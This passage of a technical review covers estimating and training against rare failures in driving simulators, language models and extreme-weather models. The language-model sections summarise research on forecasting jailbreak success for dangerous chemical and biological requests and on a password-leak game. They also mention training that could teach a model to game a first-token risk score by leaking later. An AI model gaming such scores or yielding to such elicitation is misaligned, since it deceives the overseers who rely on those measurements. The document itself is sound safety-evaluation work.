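*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) changes this idea in three ways. The method replaces the hard cutoff at each level with a penalty on safe scenarios that grows from stage to stage. It uses gradients to find which small changes make a scenario more dangerous. It also trains a neural network to transform the distributions at successive stages so that they overlap more, which makes the ratio between two stages easier to estimate.

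They proved that the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. A failure that is 1,000 times rarer therefore needs only a few more stages, whereas plain simulation would need 1,000 times as many runs. The proof holds in the limit of many samples and assumes that the random changes explore each stage fully. If the random changes never reach an isolated pocket of failures, this assumption is false and the estimate leaves those failures out.

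The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) relative errors over ten trials. Within each test, every method used the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000.

| Test | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Landing, rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
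| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The errors for the two racing models do not include any consistent bias, because even the 2 million plain runs used as the reference were too few to measure it.

Other researchers had proved that the controller in the hill-climbing test succeeds from any starting position within a certain range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, it failed 1.6 times in 100,000. The dangerous scenarios formed an irregular region that was hard to explore, so multilevel splitting did worse than plain simulation.

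The two racing models had almost the same average score, 903 for AttentionAgentRacer and 899 for WorldModelRacer, but AttentionAgentRacer had catastrophically low scores about two and a half times as often.

Like the 2018 study, this one assumes that the distribution of scenarios is known. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed distribution and the real one could make people overconfident in the system.

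### The state of driving validation

Companies use these methods, but not routinely to certify a failure rate. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, reports that practitioners already use techniques such as subset simulation. They named the large number of variables in a driving scenario as a key limitation.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two thousand plain simulations took 26 hours and produced no collisions. By the $3/n$ rule, this shows only that the scenario's collision rate is below 0.15%.

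The researchers then trained two search methods on 1,000 simulations each. The first used reinforcement learning to find position errors that cause a crash. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 new simulations, but it tended to repeat a single pattern of failure. The second used a generative model trained on increasingly dangerous errors. It caused only nine collisions in 300 simulations, but these were more varied and involved more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

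As with any search for failures, neither 94.6% nor 3% is the truck's failure rate in real use. Turning the collisions into a rate would require weights and some reason to believe that the search hadn't missed other types of failure. The researchers also assumed sensor errors at the limit of what a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring those of a real sensor, so a sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well.

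*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound applies to a finite number of runs, whereas the proof for neural bridge sampling holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity. This bound can account for chance in the simulation, but it still depends on the scenario distribution the engineers specify.

### Rare outputs of language models

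A language model may answer billions of queries, so it will probably give a harmful answer even if the chance per query is one in a hundred million. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating realistic use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method also becomes imprecise when the behavior is rare enough. Language models also lack a convenient measure of danger like time to collision. *SCARCE* therefore tries to learn one from data, for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

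In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods in a simplified setting where they could check the answers. They fed random text to three small language models and asked how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so the token would usually not appear in plain sampling.

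Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first treated each position in the text separately and favored tokens that, on average, made the target more likely. The second changed the text one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that together made the target more likely.

A third method didn't need to find any text that produced the target. Just before choosing a token, the model represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations. The method split each of about 65,000 real lists into two uncorrelated parts, combined every first part with every second part, and counted how many of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial lists would produce the target. This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

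The table shows the average loss over eight types of random text. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the measure penalizes underestimates more.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
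| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its lowest loss, 1.37, is about what an estimate ten times too high would receive. The scores also make the methods look better than they are. The importance-sampling methods often found no text that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer wouldn't have those true probabilities.

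Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and a method that applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Their splitting method was less biased and usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better when underestimates were much worse. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate, partly because the splitting method can reach activations that no actual text would produce.

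Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any given code is easy to calculate.

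All these tests used random text, a single output token and models with at most four layers. Later work is closer to real use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates the probability of harmful answers to a given prompt, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does so by altering a model's activations to make it less safe. The altered model produces harmful answers more often, and importance weights convert their frequency into an estimate for the original model. Under-coverage can occur here too, if the original model produces a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely produces.

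### Extrapolating from the observed tail

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, can help estimate the probability of failures worse than any observed. For a wide range of distributions, the far tail approaches one of three shapes: a thin tail without a limit (the Gumbel type), a power law, or a tail that ends at a maximum. Analysts can fit one of these shapes to the largest observed values and extend it to rarer ones.

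The choice of shape matters more the further the curve extends beyond the data. Suppose a temperature forecast is off by more than 5°C on one day in 100 and by more than 6°C on one day in 1,000. If each tenfold increase in rarity adds one degree, the 1-in-a-million error is 9°C. If it instead multiplies the error by 1.2, as in a power law, the error is 10.4°C. At 1 in 100 million, the errors are 11°C and 14.9°C. Both curves fit the two observations exactly. The theory also gives no rule for how far into the tail the data must reach before the final shape appears.

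Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this approach to language models. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They started from the fact that a model's answers vary, so a query that usually gets a refusal may sometimes get a harmful answer. The chance of that, which they call the query's elicitation probability, shows how close the query comes to causing a failure even if the model refuses it during the test. Their method has four steps:

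1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads the probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ queries in real use, and convert it back to a probability.

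Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The natural logarithm of the probability has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6.9 to −4.6. The straight line implies that it moves a third of the remaining distance with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

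The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, the tests usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

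A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The gap was wider for forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude for the line and 4.04 for the bell curve. A bell curve fits the ordinary queries that make up most of the data, but a small error in its tail greatly changes the estimated frequency of extreme queries.

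In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

Queries other than the worst one also add to the risk. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

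The queries actually collected in the experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, while real use may involve billions of queries. The experiments also drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution, but real attackers adjust their prompts when one fails, so the queries in real use may become more dangerous than those in the test.

### Why tail forecasts fail

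Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method of Jones and colleagues can be consistently too optimistic. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability in a set of only 2,050 prompts by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

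The forecast error has three parts. The first is chance, because only about ten high scores determine the line. With the usual fitting method, chance makes the forecast too high on average. The second is curvature. The forecast is too low if the true tail is heavier than the line assumes, and too high if it is lighter. The third comes from a rare and dangerous kind of input that occurs in real use but is missing from the test set. The line then describes only the safer inputs, so the forecast is too low. This failure is analogous to the sun crash. A better curve won't fix it if the scores on common inputs carry no information about the rare ones.

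Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

When a forecast is too low, training can also reduce the error by making the model riskier on the test inputs, which raises the forecast. In one experiment with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a risk score.

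The main language-model experiment was a game in which the model must not reveal a password. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training for forecastability reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than 6 for training only to lower the risk.

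Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, to a level where the accuracy of the forecast matters little in practice. A more informative test used real toxic prompts and a variant that changes the model as little as possible. The model still answered normally, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 3.2, which is a smaller gain. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

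Training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The password score was based only on the first token of an answer, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. The researchers checked this in 4-billion-parameter models by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. In the first training runs on the toxic prompts, however, the models stopped giving usable answers. The method also needs large sets of training inputs that include the rare dangerous kinds, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that nobody has collected.

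*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the risk of each test query, then extrapolates to unseen queries with extreme value theory. The forecasts were reliable in a test on 7,725 prompts, but this was a short extrapolation. The prompts were paraphrases of only 309 requests, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

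Even a perfect description of the tail applies only to the conditions that produced it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, once the deployment is large enough. So an engineer who finds no important difference between last year's inputs and this year's can't assume that the tail still has the same shape. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would reveal a gradual change, but a new kind of attack could cause a failure before the forecast was updated to reflect it.

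## Adding extreme events to the training data

Reweighting can't prepare a model for an event that its training data lack, because zero examples times any weight is still zero.

Suppose a city has records of electricity demand on days of up to 35°C, and demand rose by 2 megawatts per degree. Two models can both fit these records but differ above 35°C. One continues the straight line. The other predicts a rise of only 0.5 megawatts per degree, which could be right if most air conditioners are already running at full power.

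| Temperature | Recorded demand (MW) | Straight model (MW) | Bent model (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30°C | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 35°C | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 40°C | none | 90 | 82.5 |
| 45°C | none | 100 | 85 |

Both models fit every recorded day exactly, so both have zero loss however the days are weighted. More records from days below 35°C wouldn't separate them either. Which curve a neural network learns depends on its design and training settings, not on the records. *Beyond the record* points out that skillful extrapolation requires explicit assumptions about how a relation continues past the data.

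Engineers can add simulated examples, impose known statistics of the tail, or assume something about the shape of the curve. The resulting model is only as sound as the simulation's physics, the statistics or the assumption, and engineers usually can't detect a mistake in any of these from the original data.

### Simulating extremes with a physical model

Researchers at the University of Chicago and New York University say an AI model can get much better at predicting gray swans after training on only a handful of simulated ones, perhaps just five, according to a press release that Smart Cities Dive carried in April 2026. The published evidence mainly concerns how to simulate such events with little computation, rather than how much a model learns from them.

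A physical climate model can simulate a once-in-a-millennium heatwave, but it would normally have to run for thousands of simulated years to produce a few. Rare-event sampling, which works like the multilevel splitting used in driving tests, copies the simulations that seem most likely to produce a heatwave and stops the others. It usually copies the ones that are already hottest. This works for simulating unusually hot seasons, but today's temperature poorly predicts whether a week-long heatwave will begin in three weeks.

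Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used AI forecasts to choose the simulations instead. They tested the method on PlaSim, a simplified climate model that is cheap enough to run for tens of thousands of simulated years:

1. Train an AI emulator, a fast imitation of PlaSim, on 100 years of PlaSim's output.
2. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on July 2.
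3. At scheduled times, use the emulator to forecast from each simulation how hot a region will be in the week beginning August 1.
4. Copy the simulations with the hottest forecasts and stop those with the coolest.
5. Continue the remaining simulations with PlaSim, repeating steps 3 and 4 until August. Then weight the results to correct for the copying.

The emulator's forecasts only determine which simulations continue. PlaSim produces all the weather, so a poor forecast makes the method less efficient but doesn't add unphysical heatwaves to the results.

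The researchers compared several methods with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations for France and the US Midwest. A return period in the table is the average time between events at least as severe as a given one.

| Method | Simulations | Estimated return periods |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling guided by AI forecasts | 400 with PlaSim | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
| Sampling guided by current temperature | 400 with PlaSim | Level off after about 100 years, as if heatwaves had a maximum |
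| Plain simulation | 400 with PlaSim | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| Extreme value theory | 400 with PlaSim | Range includes the right answer, but is up to four times as wide as with AI guidance at about 10,000 years |
| AI emulator alone | 50,000 with the emulator | Wrong even for events expected once a decade or so |

AI guidance generally made sampling 10,000-year heatwaves more than 100 times as efficient. For France, however, the gain in the precision of the estimated probabilities peaked at 25-fold and fell to 10-fold for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues suspect sampling error. The comparison is uncertain for heatwaves this rare, because 50,000 simulated summers contain only about five of them.

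None of this tests whether an AI model forecasts better after training on the simulated heatwaves, which the paper mentions only as a possible use. The evidence for such training comes from the abstract of Hassanzadeh's talk *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, which reports that "just a few samples" can be enough. The researchers used transfer learning, which means training an existing model further on the new cases instead of starting again. The abstract gives no figures. The press release doesn't identify the five cases, the model or the size of the improvement. The *SIAM News* article it publicizes, by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, describes the cyclone-removal experiment instead.

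There is some reason to think that adding a few extreme events to the training data could help a lot. In the slides *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) trained two emulators on 100 years of PlaSim data and compared their output with a further 92,000 years. The emulators produced events much rarer than any in their training data, and the weather patterns behind them looked realistic. But the emulators could get the frequencies wrong, partly because they blurred fine detail and left out soil moisture. The slides list retraining on sampled extremes as a future step. In a case like this, the extra examples would only have to correct a model that can already produce extremes, whereas the cyclone models trained without strong storms were much further from the right answer.

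A demanding test would be to train those cyclone models further on five simulated Category 5 storms, then use them to forecast the 20 real ones from the original experiment. Repeating this with different sets of five would show how much the result depends on the choice of storms.

### Errors that simulated examples bring in

An AI model trained on simulated storms also learns the simulator's mistakes. In the rainfall comparison by Schmitt and colleagues, the physical model produced far too few days of very heavy rain, so adding its storms to the training data could teach an AI model to underestimate floods. Lancelin and colleagues don't address how well PlaSim's extremes match real ones. According to the University of Chicago, the test also left out climate change. As a next step, Hassanzadeh proposes connecting a state-of-the-art physical model to an AI model trained on real observations.

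Real data can correct some of the simulator's errors. Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues (2026), in *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning for rare climate*, propose combining simulations with historical observations to estimate the probability of very rare events. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) takes emulators that have inherited a climate model's errors and briefly retrains them on historical data, which improves their projections of heavy rainfall. Neither approach can directly check the simulator on an event more extreme than any on record.

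Choosing which simulations to add can introduce a separate error. Suppose a weather pattern in early July leads to a record heatwave one time in ten. If engineers add only the simulations that ended in a heatwave, a model trained to forecast August from July will learn that the pattern always leads to one. This is the same problem as the forecaster's dilemma, but in the training data. Engineers can avoid it by including the simulations from the same starting point that stayed cool, or by weighting the simulations to match their true frequency. The bias should be smaller for a model that learns in six-hour steps, because the current state of the atmosphere largely determines the next six hours.

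Engineers can also search for an extreme event directly. Hakim and Agrawal use gradients to find a small change in a storm's starting conditions that makes it much more severe. Starting from Hurricane Fiona in 2022, they found nearby conditions that produced a storm like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. This avoids the many wasted runs of random sampling, but it gives an example of what could happen without estimating how often it would. If the search uses an AI model, the storms it finds may share the gaps that engineers are trying to fill.

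### Supplying the statistics of the tail

Sometimes researchers can't simulate the missing events but know roughly how often outcomes of each size should occur. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025) uses this knowledge to train a model without any examples of extremes.

They begin with a theorem about what they call data-consistent estimators, models whose errors are concentrated in the extreme cases they haven't seen. Let $E$ be the set of extreme cases, $y$ the true outcome and $\hat y$ the model's prediction. Positive and negative errors can cancel, and the definition requires the net error on ordinary cases to be at most $C$ times the net error on extreme cases, with $C$ below 1. If the training data contain no extremes, then

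$$W_1 \ge (1-C)\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat y)\,\mathbf{1}_E]\bigr|$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E$ is 1 for an extreme case and 0 otherwise. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how different the distribution of the model's predictions is from the distribution of true outcomes. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

The inequality holds because two distributions are at least as far apart as their means. The difference in means is the net error on extreme cases plus the net error on ordinary ones, and the ordinary part can cancel at most a fraction $C$ of the extreme part.

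Suppose one case in 1,000 is a flood with 200 mm of rain, and the model predicts 100 mm. The extreme part of the error is 100/1,000 = 0.1 mm. With $C = 0.2$, the distributions must differ by at least 0.08 mm. This bound is small because it averages over all cases, even though the model predicts only half of the flood's rain.

The theorem also implies that if extremes have a probability of at most $\delta$, a sample of size $n \le \ln p/\ln(1-\delta)$ contains no extremes with probability at least $p$.

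The theorem shows that if a model does worse on unseen extremes, the distribution of its predictions must differ from the true distribution. Someone who knows the true distribution can therefore detect the failure, and use it in training, without any extreme examples. The theorem doesn't prove that average-loss training always misses unseen extremes, because its definition already assumes that the model does worse on them. A model that happened to extrapolate correctly wouldn't meet the definition.

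Chang and Sapsis do this by adding a penalty to the usual mean loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; z_i)+\lambda\,W_1(\text{predicted distribution},\ \text{reference distribution})$$

The first term keeps the model close to the examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Users choose one number that measures how extreme a case is, such as the highest rainfall anywhere on a map, and supply its reference distribution. They might derive the distribution from theory, estimate it from data that lack the labels needed for ordinary training, or assume it.

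### A test on rainfall maps

One of the paper's five test problems is to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones. Chang and Sapsis had 9,044 pairs of maps from 1999 to 2023 but trained only on pairs from the first six months, which contained none of the extremes of interest. They also gave the method the coarse maps for all 25 years and the true distribution of the highest rainfall on the detailed maps, with a focus on its tail. This was a favorable test, because the method received the correct frequency of extremes and had to predict only when and where they occurred.

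The ordinary model missed the tail almost completely, while the new model matched it closely. The new model was much less reliable for individual events. In two of the three examples shown, it produced an extreme event that the ordinary model largely missed, but placed it slightly wrong. In the third, it produced an extreme event on a day when none occurred.

The typical (root-mean-square) error over all maps rose by 8.1%, from 2.878 to 3.112. It rose by about 7% on maps whose highest rainfall was below the 90th percentile, and by 9–10% on the most extreme 1–5% of maps, which show the days the model was meant to improve on. Part of the reason is probably the double penalty for misplaced rain, which also favors blurred weather forecasts. A measure of spatial structure fell by only 0.3%.

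In a simpler problem, the researchers trained 20 versions of the model with different random starting values. All 20 had similar output distributions, but they put the missing peak in very different places. The tail statistics give the peak's expected height but not its location, which has to come from the examples, physical laws or other knowledge.

This makes the method better suited to planning than to warnings. In MIT's *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*, Sapsis describes Hurricane Katrina as the kind of event that happens every 30 to 40 years and asks how bad the once-a-century version would be. Many plausible answers to that question are useful to a planner, but they don't tell a forecaster which town will flood tomorrow.

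The answers also depend directly on the reference distribution. Chang and Sapsis found a typical error of 2.926 when the supplied tail was too light, 3.112 when it was correct, and 3.527 when it was too heavy. Engineers who chose the tail by minimizing this error would therefore choose one that underestimates extremes.

### Assuming how the curve continues

A model can also extrapolate from an assumption about where the variation in the data comes from. In the electricity example, suppose the official thermometer reads 35°C, but the city's average temperature can differ from that by up to 3 degrees. If demand depends on the city's actual temperature, some days recorded as 35°C were really 38°C. Demand on days recorded as 35°C would range from 74 to 86 megawatts if the line stays straight, but only from 74 to 81.5 if it bends. The spread of demand at the edge of the data therefore helps show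 the shape of the curve beyond it.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, use this idea to train a neural network that predicts the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the mean. They assume pre-additive noise, which changes the input before it passes through the curve:

$$Y=g(X+\eta)$$

Here, $X$ is the recorded input, $\eta$ is the noise and $g$ is the curve. They show that engression can extrapolate if $g$ always rises or always falls and some other conditions hold. Ordinary least-squares and quantile regression fail to extrapolate under the same conditions.

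The more common assumption is additive noise, $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise is added after the curve $f$ is applied to $X$. *Progression* (2024) explains that under this assumption, the outcomes at 35°C contain information only about the curve at 35°C. Variation in demand would be additive if it came from something unrelated to the weather, such as a factory's production schedule.

The data may not show which assumption is right. If high demand is unusually rare on 35°C days, the reason may be that the curve bends above 35°C or that the factory seldom runs at full capacity. Someone who knows how the city uses electricity has to decide which explanation is more plausible. Shen and Meinshausen report that pre-additive noise suits many real-world problems, but that doesn't establish that it suits a particular problem.

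Even if the assumption is right, the data give information about the curve only as far as the noise reaches. In the example, that limit is 38°C, so the data give no information about 45°C. *Progression* notes that with unbounded noise, the distribution of outcomes at a single input can determine the entire curve. In practice, a finite sample contains few large values of the noise, so estimates become less reliable farther from the data. The paper proposes a more general extrapolation principle, but says engression should work better where pre-additive noise is present.

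An extrapolation assumption takes much less computing power than thousands of physical simulations, which helps engineers who have little of it. However, the assumption is harder to defend for a complicated system. A person can judge whether electricity demand should keep rising with temperature, but it is less clear what to assume about the winds, pressures and humidity in a hurricane.

### Checking for lost accuracy on ordinary cases

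Adding extreme events to the training data can make a model less accurate in normal conditions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* that retraining usually either neglects the extremes or overfits them at the expense of overall performance. Their method adapts the model only for the kinds of cases in which it fails, such as typhoons, and aims to leave common forecasts unchanged.

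Engineers can measure the loss by comparing two copies of the original model. They train one further on data with the added extremes and give the other the same amount of further training on ordinary data alone. Without the second copy, they can't tell whether a change comes from the extremes or from more training. They then score both copies on the same real, ordinary cases, which neither has trained on. The average score is useful here because ordinary cases dominate it.

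A small change in the average score can hide a larger drop in accuracy for one season, region or group of users, so each needs its own score. False alarms should also be counted, since a model trained on many simulated heatwaves may start to forecast them on merely warm days. Tests on extremes should use real events wherever possible, because success on new simulated events may show only that the model has learned patterns specific to the simulator.

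Engineers should decide in advance how much accuracy on ordinary cases they are willing to lose. Suppose the loss measures actual harm, each ordinary case has a loss of 1, and the extreme event occurs once in 10,000 cases. A 1% increase in the loss on ordinary cases then adds about 100 units of harm for every extreme event, so adding extreme events to the training data is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm from each one by more than 100 units. If the event is ten times rarer than the engineers think, the reduction has to be ten times as large.

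## Training for the worst fraction of cases

Unlike adding extreme events, worst-fraction training leaves the data unchanged and minimizes the loss on the fraction of cases where the model's loss is highest. Suppose two models predict the same ten cases. Model A has a loss of 1 on nine of them and 11 on the tenth. Model B has a loss of 2.5 on the same nine and 4 on the tenth.

| Cases that count | Mean loss, model A | Mean loss, model B |
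|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.0 | 2.65 |
| Worst six | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| Worst five | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Worst two | 6.0 | 3.25 |
| Worst one | 11 | 4 |

Training on the average loss selects A, while training on the worst tenth of cases, or any worst fraction below about 57%, selects B. B lowers the loss by 7 units on the hard case but raises it by 13.5 in total on the other nine. A is better if the loss captures all the harm and hard cases stay at one in ten. B is better if the hard case does more harm than its loss suggests, or if hard cases come to make up more than about 18% of the total.

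### Conditional value at risk

The table gives CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. (This $\alpha$ is not the tail exponent of a power law.) Model A has a CVaR of 6 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 11 at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) calls CVaR a common measure in risk-averse machine learning. It also notes that when $\alpha$ is $k$ divided by the number of cases, CVaR equals the "average top-k loss", the mean of the $k$ largest losses.

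A standard formula gives the same number without sorting the cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell-\eta)_+\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a random case, $\eta$ is a threshold, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. For model A with $\alpha = 0.2$, a threshold of 1 gives 1 + 5 × (0.1 × 10) = 6, the correct value. A threshold of 5 gives 8, and a threshold of 0 gives 10. The best threshold is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. Training can adjust the threshold and the model together.

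### From nearby distributions to a threshold

DRO starts from a different concern, which is that future cases may not follow the training distribution. It chooses the model with the lowest mean loss under the worst distribution $Q$ in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Many later uncertainty sets contain the distributions that are close to the observed data by some measure of distance.

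To see how this leads back to CVaR, let $L$ be the factor by which $Q$ makes a case more or less common than it is in the training distribution. $L$ can't be negative, and its mean is 1 because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The mean loss under $Q$ is $\mathbb{E}[L\ell]$. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every distribution that makes no case more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. Then for any threshold $\eta$,

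$$\mathbb{E}[L\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[L(\ell-\eta)]\le\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell-\eta)_+\bigr]$$

The equality holds because $L$ has a mean of 1. The inequality holds because cases below the threshold can only lower the total, and no case above it can have a factor greater than $1/\alpha$. At the best threshold, the two sides are equal for the worst distribution, which gives the hardest cases a factor of $1/\alpha$ and all others zero. Minimizing the worst-case expected loss over these distributions is therefore the same as minimizing CVaR.

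Duchi and Namkoong study a broader family of uncertainty sets. For a number $k$ above 1, they measure the distance between $Q$ and the training distribution $P$ by

$$D_k(Q,P)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[L^k]-1}{k(k-1)}$$

and allow every $Q$ with a distance of at most $\rho$. The distance is zero if $Q$ is the training distribution, and it grows quickly if a few cases become much more common. The limit on the distance means that $(\mathbb{E}[L^k])^{1/k}$ can be at most $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. The same argument as before, with Hölder's inequality (a standard bound on the mean of a product) in place of the cap on $L$, leads to

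$$\max_{Q:\,D_k(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+c\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\bigr]\bigr)^{1/k_*}\Bigr\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

The formula leaves out losses below the threshold and raises the excess of the others to the power $k_*$. For a finite $k$, this gives very large losses disproportionately large weight. As $k$ goes to infinity, $k_*$ goes to 1, so the excess counts in proportion to its size, as in CVaR.

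In the ten-case example with $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the worst nearby distribution raises the share of the hard case from 10% to 40%. The worst-case mean loss is 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5 for model A and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.1 for model B, so training picks B. The best threshold for model A is −1, below all ten losses, so even the easy cases keep some weight, whereas CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would give them none.

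### What k and ρ control

A larger $\rho$ allows distributions farther from the training data. With $k = 2$, the uncertainty set includes every subgroup that makes up at least $1/(1+2\rho)$ of the cases, which is half at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 1% at $\rho = 50$.

The value of $k$ mainly affects very rare cases. The table shows the highest probability the worst distribution can give an event that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the training distribution. The first three rows use $\rho = 0.5$.

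| Uncertainty set | Power applied to the excess loss | Largest possible share of the event |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1.5$ | 3 | 2.6% |
| $k = 2$ | 2 | 1.0% |
| $k = 4$ | 4/3 | 0.16% |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ | 1 | 0.2% |

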